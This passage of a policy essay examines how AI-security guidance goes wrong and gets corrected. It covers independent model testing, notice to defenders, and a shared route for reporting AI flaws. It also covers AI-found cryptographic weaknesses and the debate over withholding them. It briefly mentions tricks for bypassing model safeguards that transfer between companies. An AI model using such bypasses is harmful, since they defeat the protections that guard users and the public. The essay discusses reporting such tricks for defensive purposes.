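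The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, can pass warnings among its members, who agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. This could help if a trick for bypassing one company's safeguards also worked on another's. Outsiders do not see the shared information, so they cannot correct errors in it.

Developers control access in the first week. OpenAI announced in September that it would release its Astra model broadly but limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, because the model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)). This is more targeted than Anthropic's staged access in April, since the public gets most of the model's abilities immediately and many more people can test them.

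### Testing by outsiders before release

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) criticizes the current system, in which companies either test their own models or choose the firms that do. It proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. In October, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds asked the administration to make federal safety standards and independent testing mandatory (Johnson 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*).

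The voluntary version is already under way. On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). They later agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January 2027. But nobody has set a date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The auditors will also work for the companies they examine, the arrangement the Federation wants to replace.

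In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that secret government testing leaves no qualified outsider to catch mistakes, because the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. Liu would have the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres take no money from AI developers and already have secure buildings and suitable staff. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Liu accepts that adding an assessor would take time and money but thinks this is manageable.

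Lost time is probably the larger drawback. If open-weight models catch up after six to seven months regardless of what the developer does, a 30-day test before defenders get the model uses up about a sixth of their head start. Testers could avoid much of this delay by working while the first defenders use the model.

The Mythos briefing would have benefited most from test results that outsiders could publish immediately. It was written in one weekend and relied mainly on Anthropic's figures. A second set of results on 7 April that stated each test's limits would have made misuse of the 72% success rate less likely. It would not have corrected the Zero Day Clock, whose figures describe attackers rather than the model.

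The same rule would have stopped the *Lancet* paper on hydroxychloroquine if an outsider had asked to inspect Surgisphere's records before publication. It might also have shortened the Log4Shell episode, because a few researchers trying to break version 2.15.0 before its release could have found the gap that Menon reported days later. But attackers already had a working method, so Apache could not have delayed the release for long.

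### Notice to defenders

Developers and governments already give early notice, sometimes publicly. On 27 August OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks using AI. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that they urged operators of critical infrastructure to secure their systems in that time. A public letter reaches everyone but can include little detail about what is coming, while notice to a chosen group, as in Project Glasswing, can include access to the model itself.

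Somebody then has to choose the group. Liu notes that the June order has no public criteria for "trusted partners" and proposes that NIST publish some, based on what an organisation does. Without them, a small water company cannot find out why it was left off the list, and a large one can use its place to win customers. With no rule for Heartbleed, Facebook had a warning but Amazon Web Services did not. A longer list also increases the risk of leaks.

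The benefit of early notice depends on whether defenders can act on it. A few more days' notice of Heartbleed in April 2014 would have let Linux distributors shorten the time their users spent without an update. But early notice does not ensure correct advice. Cloudflare had a week's notice and still misjudged the risk to private keys.

### A shared route for reporting AI flaws

A researcher who finds a way around one model's safeguards often has no obvious place to report it, although the same method may work on other companies' models. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes three remedies. Researchers would file standardised reports and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers would run open programmes for receiving reports, drawing on software companies' bug bounties, and promise not to take legal action against people who report in good faith. A shared system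 would send each report to every developer and user it concerned.

The nearest equivalents in software, CVE numbers and the CERT Coordination Center, show both the benefits and the drawbacks. Someone has to read the reports, and AI now makes it easy to write plausible but false ones, as the Linux kernel's maintainers found. Developers would also give up some legal control, and someone probing a model to misuse it could claim to be a researcher.

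A single reporting route would have fixed small coordination problems in the four episodes. Heartbleed might not have had two CVE numbers, and Finland's national centre might have passed its report to OpenSSL in less than four days. But the proposal covers flaws in AI models, and the mistakes after the Mythos announcement were mostly in the advice. Martin published detailed criticism of the Zero Day Clock a month before the briefing quoted the Clock, and no system existed to connect the criticism with the briefing. The same form could carry complaints about guidance if its designers added a field for the document and version at fault.

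### Plans, editors and dated templates

Emergency plans would settle in advance who speaks for the government. The AI Action Plan also recommended adding AI to the official playbooks for cyber incidents, and CISA ran its first exercise on an AI security incident with companies in 2024. Exercises take senior people away from other work, and planners tend to rehearse the last emergency. But exercises take little time compared with the 33,000 hours that one US cabinet department spent responding to Log4Shell.

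The strongest argument for a plan comes from 2 December 2026. That day, the NSA called AI companies' discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", while three federal bodies, including the NSA, announced that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both can be true if the danger is serious but some way off. A single notice with a date range for the danger would have explained this, and an exercise might have shown the need for one.

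Paid editors on call would check the sources of popular guidance, merge duplicate advice and record changes. The living guidelines on COVID-19 drugs show that this can work, but they relied on panels and took months to change. Guidance on AI would need to change within days, so the editors would have to stay on salary between emergencies. Five editors at, say, $200,000 each would cost $1 million a year, a tenth of the American centre's allocation. To be credible, they would also need to be independent of the companies whose models they wrote about.

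An editor with one free day could have found most of the errors in the Mythos briefing. Opening the sources would have been enough to catch the planted competition flaws, the outdated curl link and the unexplained 72%. The same editor could have corrected the misspelled setting in Apache's announcement, but finding that the setting failed took an experiment.

Standard templates are the easiest proposal to adopt. Each document would list its owner, version number and expiry date. San Diego's privacy board might then have noticed that it was attaching an old draft of the briefing. The warning about EU duties in August 2026 would also have had a review date, since the law was still changing.

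Expiry dates might have helped most with the WHO's March 2020 statement that COVID-19 was not airborne. If it had expired every month, officials would have had to reconsider it about a dozen times before the main public page changed. They might have renewed it each time, but they would have had to do so publicly and despite new evidence. However, somebody also has to renew good advice, and volunteers such as Log4j's maintainers may no longer be available.

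### Cryptography in 2026: one finding published, another withheld

These proposals all leave open how much of the evidence outsiders should see. Two discoveries in 2026, months apart and both involving Anthropic, led to opposite answers.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 July | Anthropic publishes attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature standard, and on a shortened version of the AES cipher |
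| 29 July | HAWK's designers withdraw it |
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes a theoretical attack on some encryption designed to resist quantum computers |
| 2 December | The NSA urges a faster move to that newer encryption, citing private disclosures by AI companies |
| 3 December | *The New York Times* reports that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research |
| 5 December | The two companies confirm that they found weaknesses and say they will not publish their methods |

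HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way to prove who sent a message. NIST was considering it as one of the standards meant to withstand quantum computers, which could break much of today's encryption. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Claude found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. For example, a key that would have taken 2¹²⁸ steps to break would take 2⁶⁴, about 18 billion billion times fewer. Claude did the work in about 60 hours, and no system in use was affected (eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*).

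The designers responded within a day, one of the shortest correction lags in any of these episodes. They could act that fast because the attack was public, they knew the scheme better than anyone, and no bank or browser depended on it. Withdrawing a candidate has almost no effect on users, though its designers lose years of work.

The later discoveries concern encryption already in use. In a joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had reported the weaknesses to the government and restricted access to the findings. They also said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect NIST's new standards, but they did not name any affected method. VandeHei reports that the companies have not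 cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

Weeks before the public warning, the NSA reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research. Faisal (2026) writes in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team coordinating closely with it. Neither company had confirmed the request by then. Their joint statement does not mention a pause, and VandeHei could not establish whether every company had complied.

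The timing made good advice easy to misread. On Monday 30 November, readers learned that AI had found a weakness in some of the newer encryption, and on Wednesday the NSA told organisations to adopt the newer encryption quickly. Monday's attack would need quantum computers far beyond any that exist, and Wednesday's warning was about the older encryption. But the companies didn't explain that the two were unrelated until Saturday, and before then someone who connected them could reasonably have waited to switch.

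Even specialists struggled to assess the threat. *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (Ben-Sasson, 2026), a cryptographer's essay of 4 December, treats the NSA's warning as a call to prepare for quantum computers, which was only partly right. Shafi Goldwasser's essay, published the same day, connects the warning to the AI companies' disclosures. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week in which cryptocurrency prices plunged and security experts could not tell how severe the threat was.

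### Careful disclosure or a pause

Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports withholding details that threaten systems in use while people assess them and prepare a remedy, but she opposes slowing the research itself (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She argues that cryptography became strong through decades of open attack and review, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She also co-founded an encryption company, which she names in the essay, so she has a commercial interest in the field's growth.

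The companies' own account supports her second reason. Two laboratories found weaknesses separately within months of each other, much as Google and Codenomicon both found Heartbleed, so a third group may be close. In a passage Willison (2026) quoted in July, Matthew Green, another cryptographer, added that the world is already moving from old encryption to new. He argued that this makes it a good time to learn which methods fail, unless AI turns out to undermine all of them.

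The argument for secrecy is that people replace encryption slowly. Three weeks after Heartbleed, most operators had not replaced their certificates, even though the job was routine and had clear instructions. Replacing the encryption algorithms requires new software at both ends of every connection. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have more money and expertise than most organizations, expect to finish replacing theirs in the first half of 2027. If someone published a working attack today, attackers could use it long before a typical hospital had changed anything, and they could also decrypt traffic they had recorded earlier.

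According to VandeHei, intelligence officials also worry that China could steal the work from the companies and build on it. This is a reason to pause the work as well as keep it secret, since a discovery nobody has made cannot be stolen. But a pause protects people only until a foreign laboratory makes the same discovery. If the six- to seven-month gap between open-weight and closed models also held for this kind of mathematics, a discovery from the summer of 2026 would be within wider reach by early or mid 2027. That is about when the two companies expect to finish their migration, and probably before most others finish theirs.

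Withholding the method for a limited time therefore looks justified for encryption in use, but HAWK shows that it is unnecessary for a scheme nobody depends on. A long pause in research is harder to defend because it would delay the discovery of weaknesses in the new standards. Organisations are now adopting those standards in a hurry, and flaws are best found before everyone has switched.

### What a crowd can check when the evidence is missing

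How much strangers can correct depends on the kind of result. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on Green's blog, explains that a complete break, such as the one of HAWK, is very easy to verify because the discoverer can share the code and anyone can see whether it recovers keys and signs messages of their choosing. A faster but still impractical attack, like the one on shortened AES, is much harder to confirm because nobody can run it to the end. A computer-checked proof helps, but an expert still has to check that the theorem states what people think it does.

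Outsiders have only the wording of the announcements to go on when assessing the December findings. From that wording, they noticed an apparent conflict between the two government notices. They can also check the advice in ways that don't depend on the findings. Moving to quantum-resistant encryption was sound before any AI company found anything, and engineers can test whether a migration guide works without knowing why the NSA is in a hurry.

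Outsiders cannot check how urgent the response should be. A company deciding between a two-year programme and a six-month emergency needs to know which methods are affected and how expensive an attack would be, and the companies have published neither. Bitcoin owners need to know whether the elliptic-curve mathematics behind bitcoin's signatures is affected, and The Rupture Brief notes that the joint statement leaves this open. If the official assessment is wrong, no outsider can correct it in about an hour, the way Bechler corrected Apache. Rumours spread instead, including one that Anthropic had broken RSA, a widely used encryption method.

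Some checking is possible without full publication. The government could show the findings to a few independent cryptographers who agreed to keep them secret but could publicly confirm or dispute the stated level of danger. Liu's proposed assessors would suit this role, since several already do classified work. A small panel reading the same documents could all make the same mistake, but even one outsider with the evidence could contradict a careless official summary.

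The companies could also leave a sealed record by publishing a digital fingerprint of a document now and the document itself years later. Anyone could then confirm that the document had not been altered. Researchers could compare what officials knew in December 2026 with what they told the public, and measure the correction lag. This would not help a company that has to choose its migration date now.
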